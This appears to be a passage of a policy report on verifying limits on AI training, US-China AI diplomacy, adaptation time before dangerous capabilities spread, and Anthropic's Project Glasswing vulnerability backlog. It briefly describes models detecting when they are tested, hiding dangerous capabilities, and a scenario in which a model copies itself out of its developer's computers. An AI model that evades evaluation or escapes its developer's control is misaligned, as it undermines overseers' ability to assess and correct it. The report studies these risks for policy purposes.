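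| Workload checks | False declarations; chip time that nobody can explain | Anything on chips outside the scheme | Mostly research, with little testing against a determined cheat |
| Inspections and embedded evaluators | Unsafe practices and undeclared work at a known site | Hidden sites and stolen copies | Starting voluntarily at companies; absent between rival states |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and the intentions behind them | Small teams of loyal or frightened staff | An old method with patchy legal protection |

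Large data centres are the easiest part to verify. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the world's largest operational AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. A site like that needs substations, cooling equipment and years of construction, so no government could hide one from satellites for long.

Smaller projects are harder to find because they need fewer chips and less power. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If a training run achieves 40% of that speed for 100 days, each chip contributes about 3.5 × 10^21 operations. A run of 10^26 operations therefore needs about 29,000 chips. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, the site draws about 40 megawatts, which is still conspicuous. A run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 needs only about 290 chips drawing 0.4 megawatts, equipment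 that would fit in an ordinary commercial building. Newer chips do more with each watt, so both power figures will fall.

Satellites could therefore help enforce a cap at the frontier but could not enforce MIRI's cap, so Scher and colleagues rely on tracking chips. Inspectors would record each advanced chip as it left the factory, follow its sale, and count the chips at each declared site. This is feasible because few factories can make advanced chips. The main gap is the chips that companies have already sold, since inspectors who start with an incomplete list can't tell which chips are missing. Rules requiring chips to report their location would help.

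Koonin and The New Indian Express both argue that knowing where chips are does not show what they are being used for. That is true for observers outside the building, but inspectors inside it could learn more. A developer could declare each training run and keep its code, its data and copies of the model saved during training. Inspectors would repeat a random stretch of the run on a computer they trusted and compare the result with the next saved copy. If the two didn't match, the declaration would be false.

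A truthful declaration can be incomplete, so inspectors would also have to account for the rest of the chips' time. A lower cap makes this much harder, even if everyone cooperates, because a smaller hidden run would break it. On the same assumptions, 100,000 H100s can perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. Inspectors could leave more than a quarter of the chips' time unexplained and still rule out a hidden run of 10^26 operations, but they would have to explain more than 99.7% of it to rule out a run of 10^24.

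In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) identify six largely independent layers of verification for AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use separate devices attached to the hardware, for instance to monitor the data that passes between chips. The other three depend on people and include whistleblower programmes. Anyone cheating would have to defeat several layers at once. But the researchers report that many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't been tested against serious attempts to fool them.

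The devices must also be acceptable to both the Chinese and American governments. China has little reason to trust a monitoring feature that an American company designed, and the United States would not want Chinese inspectors close enough to copy a model. Any device would have to confirm compliance while revealing almost nothing else, and both sides would need to be able to take it apart.

Whistleblowers may be the best defence against a hidden site. A frontier project needs hundreds of skilled staff, any of whom might talk, and the 1,200 signatures on the July letter suggest that quite a few would. Speaking out is much more dangerous in China, so whistleblowers would probably reveal more about American violations than Chinese ones. This supports Koonin's worry that open societies would be easier to police.

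### Scattered chips, copied models and better algorithms

Developers can train a model on chips in many places, connected by the internet. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, using machines on three continents. The run processed a trillion tokens (units of text) and took about 6 × 10^22 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. MIRI's proposed treaty would have required the run to be declared, but it was about 6% of the size the treaty would ban. Slow connections make distributed training inefficient, and a much larger run would still need thousands of chips. Chip accounting can therefore limit distributed training even when satellites can't detect it.

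It can do nothing about a finished model that someone has stolen or downloaded. Inspectors might notice a large service running the model for millions of users, but they would probably miss a few chips running it for one criminal.

Improvements in algorithms are the more fundamental problem for any fixed cap. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 operations four years from now would match the performance of one 64 times as large today. States could lower the cap each year, but they would then have to detect ever smaller clusters. MIRI's proposed treaty would ban certain research to slow these improvements, but inspectors would find that ban the hardest part to check, because a few people can devise better algorithms without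 a data centre.

The same difficulty affects Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He models it on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. The New Indian Express replies that countries can count missiles by satellite, but nobody outside a data centre can measure how fast AI is improving itself. Embedded evaluators might be able to measure it, so a speed limit could work for companies that admit them. A limit between the United States and China would require each country to let the other's inspectors into its best laboratories, or to trust a third party's.

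The paper finds a better precedent in the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Governments banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where others could detect them, but still allowed underground tests because those could go undetected. An AI agreement based on the same principle would first cover very large training runs at declared sites. It would leave out much of what worries Amodei, but Koonin is wrong to suggest that there would be nothing to inspect.

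### Preparing to slow down without deciding to

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, starts from the employees' letter and asks what a government should do if it isn't sure that slowing down is wise. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find good evidence that companies are moving towards fully automated AI research. They are less certain how much this will speed up AI or how dangerous it will be, and they don't know whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the harm from clumsy regulation.

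They therefore recommend preparing now and slowing down only if research crosses a risk threshold. The government would set thresholds in advance for when automated research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company's research crossed one, the company would have incentives to move staff and computing from the riskiest work to making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Most development would continue. The Sanders–Casar bill would instead stop advanced development first and write the rules afterwards.

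Fist and colleagues also set conditions for the preparations. A measure should target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and should hold back the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should be cheap, or useful anyway, if the feared risks never appear. It should not disadvantage cautious companies and countries, or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

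The 23 measures that pass these tests cover seven areas: transparency, the government's own expertise, risk management, verification, resilience, competition with China, and diplomacy. The transparency measures, for example, call for companies to voluntarily publish what they know about the science of automated research. Companies would have legal duties only for risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection and documents describing how a model should behave. The verification measures include funding for technology that lets governments make agreements without trusting each other, which is what the employees had asked for.

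This is the most practical of the positions, since most of the work would be worth doing under any policy. One weakness is that someone must notice that a threshold has been crossed, and Fist and colleagues themselves warn that automated research could accelerate with little notice while the best information stays inside companies. Another is that a government would then need the legal power to act within days. One bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development in such an emergency.

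The other weak point is China. Fist and colleagues want the United States to extend its lead, both to buy time and to gain influence in negotiations. Amodei similarly supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, along with measures against the theft and copying of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. A lead gives the leader room to slow down, but a rival losing access to chips may conclude that talk of safety is a way to keep it behind, as China's state press has already said.

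### What the United States and China have agreed

As a first step, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed at their September 2026 summit in Washington to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. According to the White House, the two sides also agreed to call AI "super intelligence". This is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the dialogue's title does not mean the governments are discussing the kind of system that Sanders and Casar want to ban.

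A second understanding followed in November, when the two presidents met in China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding is broad, but it is unclear what "involved" requires. An officer who has five seconds to approve a target that a machine has chosen is involved in some sense. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. The understanding would also be very hard to verify, because satellite photographs of a missile launcher do not show who decides to fire it.

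Neither the United States nor China has accepted a limit on training, a pause or inspections by the other. Trump told the United Nations in September that "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In November he again rejected "any form of globalist regulation". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American hegemony. The newspaper's attack gives little sign that Beijing wants limits on the pace of its AI development, though it is not a formal refusal.

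Supporters of restraint disagree about what to do next. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, did not expect the September talks to produce a treaty, but argued that it would be foolish not to discuss the speed of development when rogue AI incidents had given both sides a reason to listen. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes involving more countries, through a United Nations process on verification and a body with the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. This might look fairer to countries that build no frontier AI, but it could work only if the two countries that build most of it let inspectors in.

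Chatham House, a British research institute, thinks binding agreement on most of these matters is close to impossible until a crisis makes inaction too damaging. It points out that governments agreed on nuclear safety norms after Chernobyl and on stronger bank capital rules after the 2008 financial crisis, although experts had understood both risks for years. It also warns that a crisis tends to produce some kind of governance, which may be bad if nobody has done the technical work beforehand. For AI, that work would include building a register of chips and testing monitoring devices by having both sides try to fool them. Governments could start both tasks without agreeing to slow AI development.

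## How much time restriction buys and when preparation is worth more

No international limit on AI training is in force, so a government that restricts a dangerous capability today can usually only delay its spread. The value of the delay depends on how long it lasts and what people do in the meantime. Computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose economic effects will arrive slowly, think the delay is too short to base policy on. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they urge governments to invest in resilience instead.

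### The case against extraordinary measures

Their essay answers the writer Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of AI's economic effects but not of its dangers. He thinks AI is abnormal because it acquires dangerous abilities that even its developers don't foresee. In his view this justifies extraordinary regulation, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan find this vague, so they give three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

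1. It is precautionary, restricting an activity because of harm that people expect rather than harm that has happened. It is more extraordinary still if a less restrictive measure would deal with the risk.
2. It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm. A limit on what AI companies may release burdens those companies and their honest customers, as well as the criminal.
3. It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

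The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. Voluntary testing before release is rated low on this scale, and export controls on chips are considered modest. The marks don't determine whether a measure is wise. Few people object to ordinary laws on who may buy explosives, though those laws have the first two marks.

Their main precedent is encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software because it feared criminals would use it to hide from the police. It also proposed backdoors that would let officials read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and later executive decisions undid the restrictions. Officials had seen the danger clearly but had greatly underestimated the benefit of encryption, which now protects online banking and shopping.

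The comparison is somewhat too favorable to AI, because encryption mainly protects its user, while a model that finds software flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders. A closer precedent in the same essay is the fuzzer, a program that feeds unusual inputs to other software until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone can download them, yet they have mostly helped defenders, who have better access to the systems they test. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet is a less reassuring precedent. Fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and Kapoor and Narayanan think government action might have reduced the damage.

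Their practical objection is that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on "a single chokepoint". One breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and the damage would be worse in a country that had neglected its defences. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner describes a nonproliferation plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that has three barriers rather than one: tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights against theft, and building safeguards into models. But all three would fail together if somebody outside the scheme trained an equivalent model cheaply and published it. The objection is therefore fair, although barriers that may fail later are still useful until they do.

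Kapoor and Narayanan also expect the restrictions to grow, because keeping a capability away from criminals for years would require a government to control open-weight models and perhaps paid access to closed ones. They ask supporters of restrictions to state in advance how far they would go. One possible answer is to restrict a capability only for as long as defenders need to prepare for it, which requires estimating how long the restriction can last.

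### How long the lag lasts

The essay puts the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most. Epoch AI measured it in May 2026 with an index that combines many tests of AI ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months, or six if the open model must score higher than the closed one rather than just be statistically close to it.

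The real lag may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests. Closed laboratories also keep some of their best models unreleased, so the index does not include them.

For misuse, the lag in a particular dangerous skill matters more than the average lag. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag for cyberattacks at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. One simulation was a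 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated networks had no defenders, so the results don't show that these models could break into a well-guarded company.

Both of those Claude models came before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. Open-weight developers may take longer to match these. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber than the strongest closed American models. The British and American institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model. The Decoder reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the American leaders by a wide margin, and did not refuse to help with attacks. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on cyber. The lag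 has stayed within a fairly narrow range, and these figures don't show it shrinking towards zero.

When the lag ends, attackers can use the capability without a developer watching them, and they may also pay less for it. AISI estimates that, at advertised rates, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude, and so may not need the best model.

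### Why catching up gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain that rivals can catch up because the same investment yields a better-performing model over time. Better hardware increases the number of operations a dollar buys, which doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better algorithms increase the performance that a given number of operations yields. In image recognition, they halved the operations needed for a given accuracy about every nine months.

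These gains multiply, so together they would halve the cost about every six and a half months, or cut it roughly 160-fold in four years. Actual costs have fallen at close to that rate. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

As training gets cheaper, more people can afford a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys a better model, which they call the performance effect, so the richest developers move ahead while others reach the level those developers used to be at. The largest investors will therefore usually discover a dangerous capability first, and a government that watches them gets some warning before the capability spreads.

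Specialised models are an exception. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed. A small laboratory could develop a dangerous biological model of that size before any frontier company had anything similar. There would then be no lag to give governments advance warning.

It is also unclear how much small developers benefit from better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the capability achievable with a fixed amount of training compute rises by between 0.1 and 1.6 units a year on its scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured progress may come from training at larger scale, which would make it less useful to anyone with a small budget.

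But a criminal doesn't need to train a model if a company publishes one. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5 scored 148 less than six months later. Kimi K2.5 took less than a tenth as many operations to train, although the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. Almost no criminal group could have afforded even the cheaper training run, but these groups can get the model because its developer, Moonshot, released it for free. The measured lag therefore depends both on the cost of training and on whether a few companies, most of them Chinese, publish their models. It could lengthen quickly if those companies stopped, but governments elsewhere have little influence over that decision.

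### Using the adaptation buffer

Toner calls the time before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She agrees that terrorists might use AI to attack power grids or make pathogens, but she objects to the idea of keeping the necessary capability from them indefinitely.

She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin with large enrichment plants but would eventually have to investigate anyone who owned enough land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Similarly, a fixed level of AI capability takes less computing power to reach each year, so restricting it requires increasingly broad inspections. Policies aimed only at the moving frontier are easier to sustain. Export controls, for example, can't stop someone from putting eight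 chips in a basement, but they may limit who can build the largest clusters.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Governments and companies can delay wide release, which she supports if the delay is limited and targeted. They can also forecast a capability more clearly, so that preparation starts sooner. A simple illustration shows how the two interact. Let *L* be the lag before a capability becomes widely available, *T* the time that defenders need, and *s* how long after its first appearance they start work, all in months. Then:

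exposure = max(0, *s* + *T* − *L*)

The table gives the exposure in months if defenders need six months. The figures are invented, although the two lags match the ends of AISI's range.

| When defenders start | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Two months before the capability appears (*s* = −2) | 0 | 0 |
| As soon as it appears (*s* = 0) | 2 | 0 |
| When it becomes widely available (*s* = *L*) | 6 | 6 |

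Restriction achieves nothing in the bottom row, where defenders wait for wide release and are then exposed for six months however long the restriction lasted. An extra month of delay saves a month of exposure only if defenders are already at work and would otherwise finish late. Delay also makes little difference to the slowest defenders. A hospital that needs two years to replace its old software would be exposed for 20 months with a four-month lag, and for 19 if a government added another month. The hospital would gain much more from help replacing the software faster.

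The formula measures months instead of damage, and it treats defenders as unprotected until they finish, although real defences improve gradually. It also leaves out that a spy or thief may get the capability before its wide release, and that new capabilities arrive while defenders are still dealing with the previous one. Toner worries most about this last problem, and is pessimistic about a world in which several new threats, economic disruption and a geopolitical crisis all arrive within a few years.

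Better forecasts depend on tests that reveal what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Toner wants people to act on this kind of warning. But models have become better at detecting when they are being tested, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release, and the buffer would shrink without anyone knowing.

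In practice, Toner's position is close to Kapoor and Narayanan's, since they also accept light measures that give defenders time to prepare. She thinks many supporters of nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two as well, but have made their position sound more extreme than it is.

### When a cut in damage beats a cut in risk

Delay is only one aim of prevention. A government can also make a disaster less likely by requiring domestic developers to take more care. Whether this does more good than reducing the damage from a disaster depends largely on how much of the risk comes from abroad.

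Another illustration with invented figures makes the comparison. Suppose that over some period there is a probability *h* of a disaster caused by AI developed at home, and a probability *f* of one caused by AI developed abroad. If the two are independent, the probability of at least one disaster is:

*p* = 1 − (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*)

If a disaster causes damage *D*, the expected loss is *pD*. A government could halve the home risk or improve its defences enough to cut *D* by 30%, wherever the disaster originates.

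| Home risk | Foreign risk | *p* at first | *p* after halving home risk | Fall in expected loss from halving home risk | Fall from cutting damage by 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 14.5% | 24% | 30% |
| 10% | 30% | 37% | 33.5% | 9% | 30% |
| 30% | 5% | 33.5% | 19.3% | 43% | 30% |

Better defences do more good in the first two cases, and prevention does more in the third. With a home risk of 10%, halving it is the better choice only if the foreign risk is below about 6%. A country that hosts no frontier developer is a more extreme case than the second row, because it has almost no home risk to halve. The United States could be the third case if its own companies are by far the most likely source of a disaster. Limited control is therefore a much stronger argument for resilience in some countries than in others.

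A government can also do both. In the first row, halving the home risk and cutting the damage by 30% would together reduce the expected loss by 47%.

The formula for *p* holds only if disasters from the two sources are statistically independent. That is doubtful, because developers use similar methods and might make the same mistake at about the same time. The comparison also treats foreign risk as fixed, but domestic rules could change it. If better security at home prevented thefts that account for a quarter of the foreign risk, expected loss in the second row would fall by 29% instead of 9%. If strict rules instead drove enough work abroad to raise the foreign risk from 30% to 35%, *p* would rise to 38%, slightly worse than doing nothing. Koonin fears this outcome. Which effect is more likely depends on the rule, and a requirement to guard model weights seems much less likely to drive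 developers away than a ban on training.

The table also leaves out cost. Halving the home risk might mean supervising five companies, whereas cutting the damage by 30% could mean rebuilding the computer systems of thousands of hospitals. But many defences would be worth having anyway.

### Harm that nobody can repair

People can cut *D* only if they can still respond. For an attack on a power grid, Bernardi and colleagues list spare capacity, rapid repair plans and compensation as ways to reduce *D*. A permanent loss of control to AI would leave nobody able to use them, so the 30% column in the table would be zero for that kind of harm.

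Toner says her argument doesn't cover loss of control. People have long experience of dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but none of machines more capable than themselves, and she is much less confident that anyone could adapt to those. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues for more resilience but still thinks prevention has the greater expected value against threats to human existence. These exceptions seriously limit the case for adaptation, since many people want restrictions because they fear such threats.

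But prevention can't guarantee safety either while developers in other countries carry on, and not every loss of control would be total. In one of Mengesha's scenarios, a model copies itself out of its developer's computers but then fails to improve itself. Somebody would have to find the copies, work out what they were doing and decide who had the authority to shut them down. A country that had prepared for this might keep the incident from becoming permanent.

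Irreversibility also affects how long to wait before releasing a model. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society vulnerable. When the decision is whether to publish weights, releasing a dangerous model is a much worse error than waiting a few months needlessly, because the release can't be undone. This supports a pause for testing, but it is a much weaker argument for an indefinite ban, because the losses from waiting grow each month while further tests may reveal little.

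### When better AI favours the attacker

The adaptation buffer is most useful if defenders can turn a better model into better protection. In software they often can, by finding and fixing flaws before attackers exploit them. Pilz and colleagues warn that biology may be different. Even a very good protein model may not yield a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Defenders also lose the advantage of a better model once further improvement makes no practical difference. For capabilities that strongly favour attack, Pilz and colleagues want governments to develop ways of restricting their spread before the capabilities appear.

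*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* similarly argues that targeted restrictions on some capabilities will be justified. A government could limit access to certain models, require companies to filter their models' outputs, or make outputs traceable to users. Such rules would interfere with honest users far less than a general limit on AI would.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a would-be bioterrorist needs more than information, because he also has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and acquire practical skills that are hard to learn from a text. Governments can make these steps harder by screening orders for synthetic DNA or tracking dangerous materials. The reply is convincing as long as the physical steps remain difficult, and it gives governments a reason to secure them early. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also treats the balance between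 attack and defence as something people can change, often by developing AI systems that specialise in defence.

In software, publishing a fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after the fixes became public but before users received them. It did this for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. *T* therefore has to include the time until users install the update. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives defenders early use of Mythos Preview. Kapoor and Narayanan consider such efforts important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals and small government agencies lack the staff to use such help.

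### Weak governments and missing money

Resilience also demands more of a government than restriction does. A president can restrict a handful of companies with one order, but protecting thousands of hospitals, schools and power companies requires passing laws, finding money, getting agencies to cooperate and spreading warnings quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government is not known for being good at this. They note that it had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides of the debate support, such as transparency and audits. They think extraordinary measures look attractive because of this poor record, and because making AI companies bear the burden is morally satisfying.

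Their answer is to get better at ordinary policymaking. This is sensible advice for the next twenty years, but the lag is four to seven months. If a legislature takes two years to fund better defences, those two years are part of *s*, and the exposure grows accordingly. Restriction also needs competent officials, but fewer. A government that can't prepare in time therefore has some reason to use the restrictions it can manage, provided it uses the delay to prepare.

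Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. But someone must still bear the burden, and Mengesha argues that few volunteer because everyone shares the benefits of robust institutions, while the burden falls on whoever must slow down, narrow a product's use or keep staff on standby. Each organisation would therefore prefer that others take it on. The *International AI Safety Report* found little evidence for resilience measures, which makes it even harder to persuade a finance ministry to fund them.

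Mengesha thinks a country with poor defences should build resilience rather than put everything into prevention, because lack of resilience is what makes prevention "the only available, yet ultimately insufficient, strategy". Even prevention that works 99% of the time will probably fail eventually. If each of 50 dangerous models had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 40%. His argument doesn't require spending less on prevention, but it suggests that the next pound may do more good elsewhere, since so much of the existing effort is already preventive.

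He proposes a public register of response plans. Officials would describe possible emergencies, and AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do, what would trigger it and what resources they had set aside. The authority could then look for gaps, such as two organisations that each expect the other to act first. A company might have to post a bond and lose it if it failed to act as promised.

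This would be cheap compared with replacing a hospital's computers, and it would save some of the time people spend in a crisis deciding who is in charge. But it is untested, and it needs a public authority that can judge whether a plan is serious. It also can't supply the engineers or money that a good plan may require.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect governments that neglect resilience to impose harsher and less effective restrictions later. If this is right, companies that want to keep publishing open-weight models have a strong interest in helping to pay for everyone else's defences.

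## Software security after Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic tried something close to what Toner recommends. It withheld a model with dangerous new abilities from the public and gave selected defenders early access so they could fix important software before similar models spread. Seven months later, the defenders had found far more flaws than they had fixed.

### Why Anthropic withheld the model

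Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and its skill at finding security flaws comes from its ability to write and reason about code. On 7 April, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

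In independent tests by Britain's AISI in April, Mythos Preview finished a 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. By late May it had become the first model to complete both of AISI's simulations, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated that the length of task AI models can complete 80% of the time was doubling about every four months. If that continues, Mythos Preview's exceptional performance in April will look ordinary within a year or so.

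Anthropic said it withheld the model because it expected other companies to build equally capable models soon and thought no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. So it offered Mythos Preview to eleven large organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They would scan their own code and the open-source code they depend on, fix the flaws they found and share what they learned. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

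The plan can protect vulnerable organisations that don't have the model. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, the fix protects any hospital that installs the update, even if the hospital is not part of Project Glasswing.

On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join Project Glasswing, all of which had to meet its security requirements. They included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The article also cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency received access.

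Anthropic soon moved from restricting the model to restricting particular uses of it. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) said that safeguards had to be both strong and precise, because the same skills help attackers and defenders, and that the company had not yet developed any that were good enough. Within days, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable 5 made the model broadly available but blocked cyber work that could help either attackers or defenders. Anthropic had in effect given up some precision, since such a block also stops defenders.

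Vetted defenders can apply for looser limits. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a programme with three levels of access (CNA, *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*). The first covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software, and the second adds authorised tests of an organisation's own security. The third has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. The public version of its GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, but OpenAI said in September that it would use Daybreak to widen access and loosen safeguards for approved users.

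### From discovery to installation

Anthropic's scans of open-source software are the best evidence of what happens after a model finds a flaw. Anyone can use and inspect open-source code, and volunteers maintain much of it.

1. **Discovery.** A model reports a possible flaw, which Anthropic adds to a list of candidates.
2. **Triage.** One of six outside security firms reproduces the problem, decides whether it is real and rates how serious it is.
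3. **Disclosure.** The firm or Anthropic reports the flaw privately to the software's maintainers. By convention they have 90 days before the details become public, or about 45 days after a patch if they finish one sooner.
4. **Patch.** The maintainers write a fix, test it and release it.
5. **Installation.** Everyone who runs the software updates it.

Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) gives totals for most of these steps. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the disclosure and patch totals for May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, so readers can see how the backlog has changed.

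| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The first delay is at triage. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about 17% of the total, and confirmed 6,009. But only 1,862 findings had gone to maintainers after such a review. Some of the rest are duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed flaws are waiting because nobody has had time to report them.

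To speed things up, Anthropic has sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for all findings. On 8 October it also launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Both measures shorten Anthropic's queue by leaving maintainers to check the findings.

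The second delay is in patching. Between May and November, maintainers fixed about 100 of the reported flaws a month. At that rate, fixing the remaining 4,458 would take almost four years. The actual time is probably shorter, because some reports are mistaken and Anthropic thinks it misses patches that maintainers release without an announcement. In May, the company said serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, but maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them by then. If the average covers only finished patches, it understates the delay because it excludes flaws that were still unpatched. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

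Organisations that fix their own code can patch flaws much faster than open-source projects. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Claude Security, a scanning tool, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker model already on general sale. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to open-source projects' usual reliance on volunteers and a formal disclosure process, and a better model would do little to change either.

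Glasswing's partners have reported a much larger number, at least 129,000 verified flaws found between April and July, and Anthropic's open-source scans had added about 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports just over 9,300 patches and notes that only 33 organisations supplied data. If each patch fixed one flaw, about 7% of the flaws were patched, and more than two-thirds of the serious ones remained unpatched even if every patch went to a serious flaw. Anthropic believes the real number of discoveries is at least five times higher, but the partners' figures are survey answers that outsiders cannot check.

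A patch protects people only once it is installed, and the dashboard does not track installation. Anthropic warns that a patch it counts may not be widely installed. Releasing a patch can also make delays in installing it more dangerous, because the fix can reveal the flaw, as Epoch AI found with Firefox.

### Are the discoveries as good as they look?

The most persistent outside critic is Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it could attribute to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026. Attackers had exploited only two. Garrity takes this as a sign that the flaws are less dangerous than Anthropic suggested.

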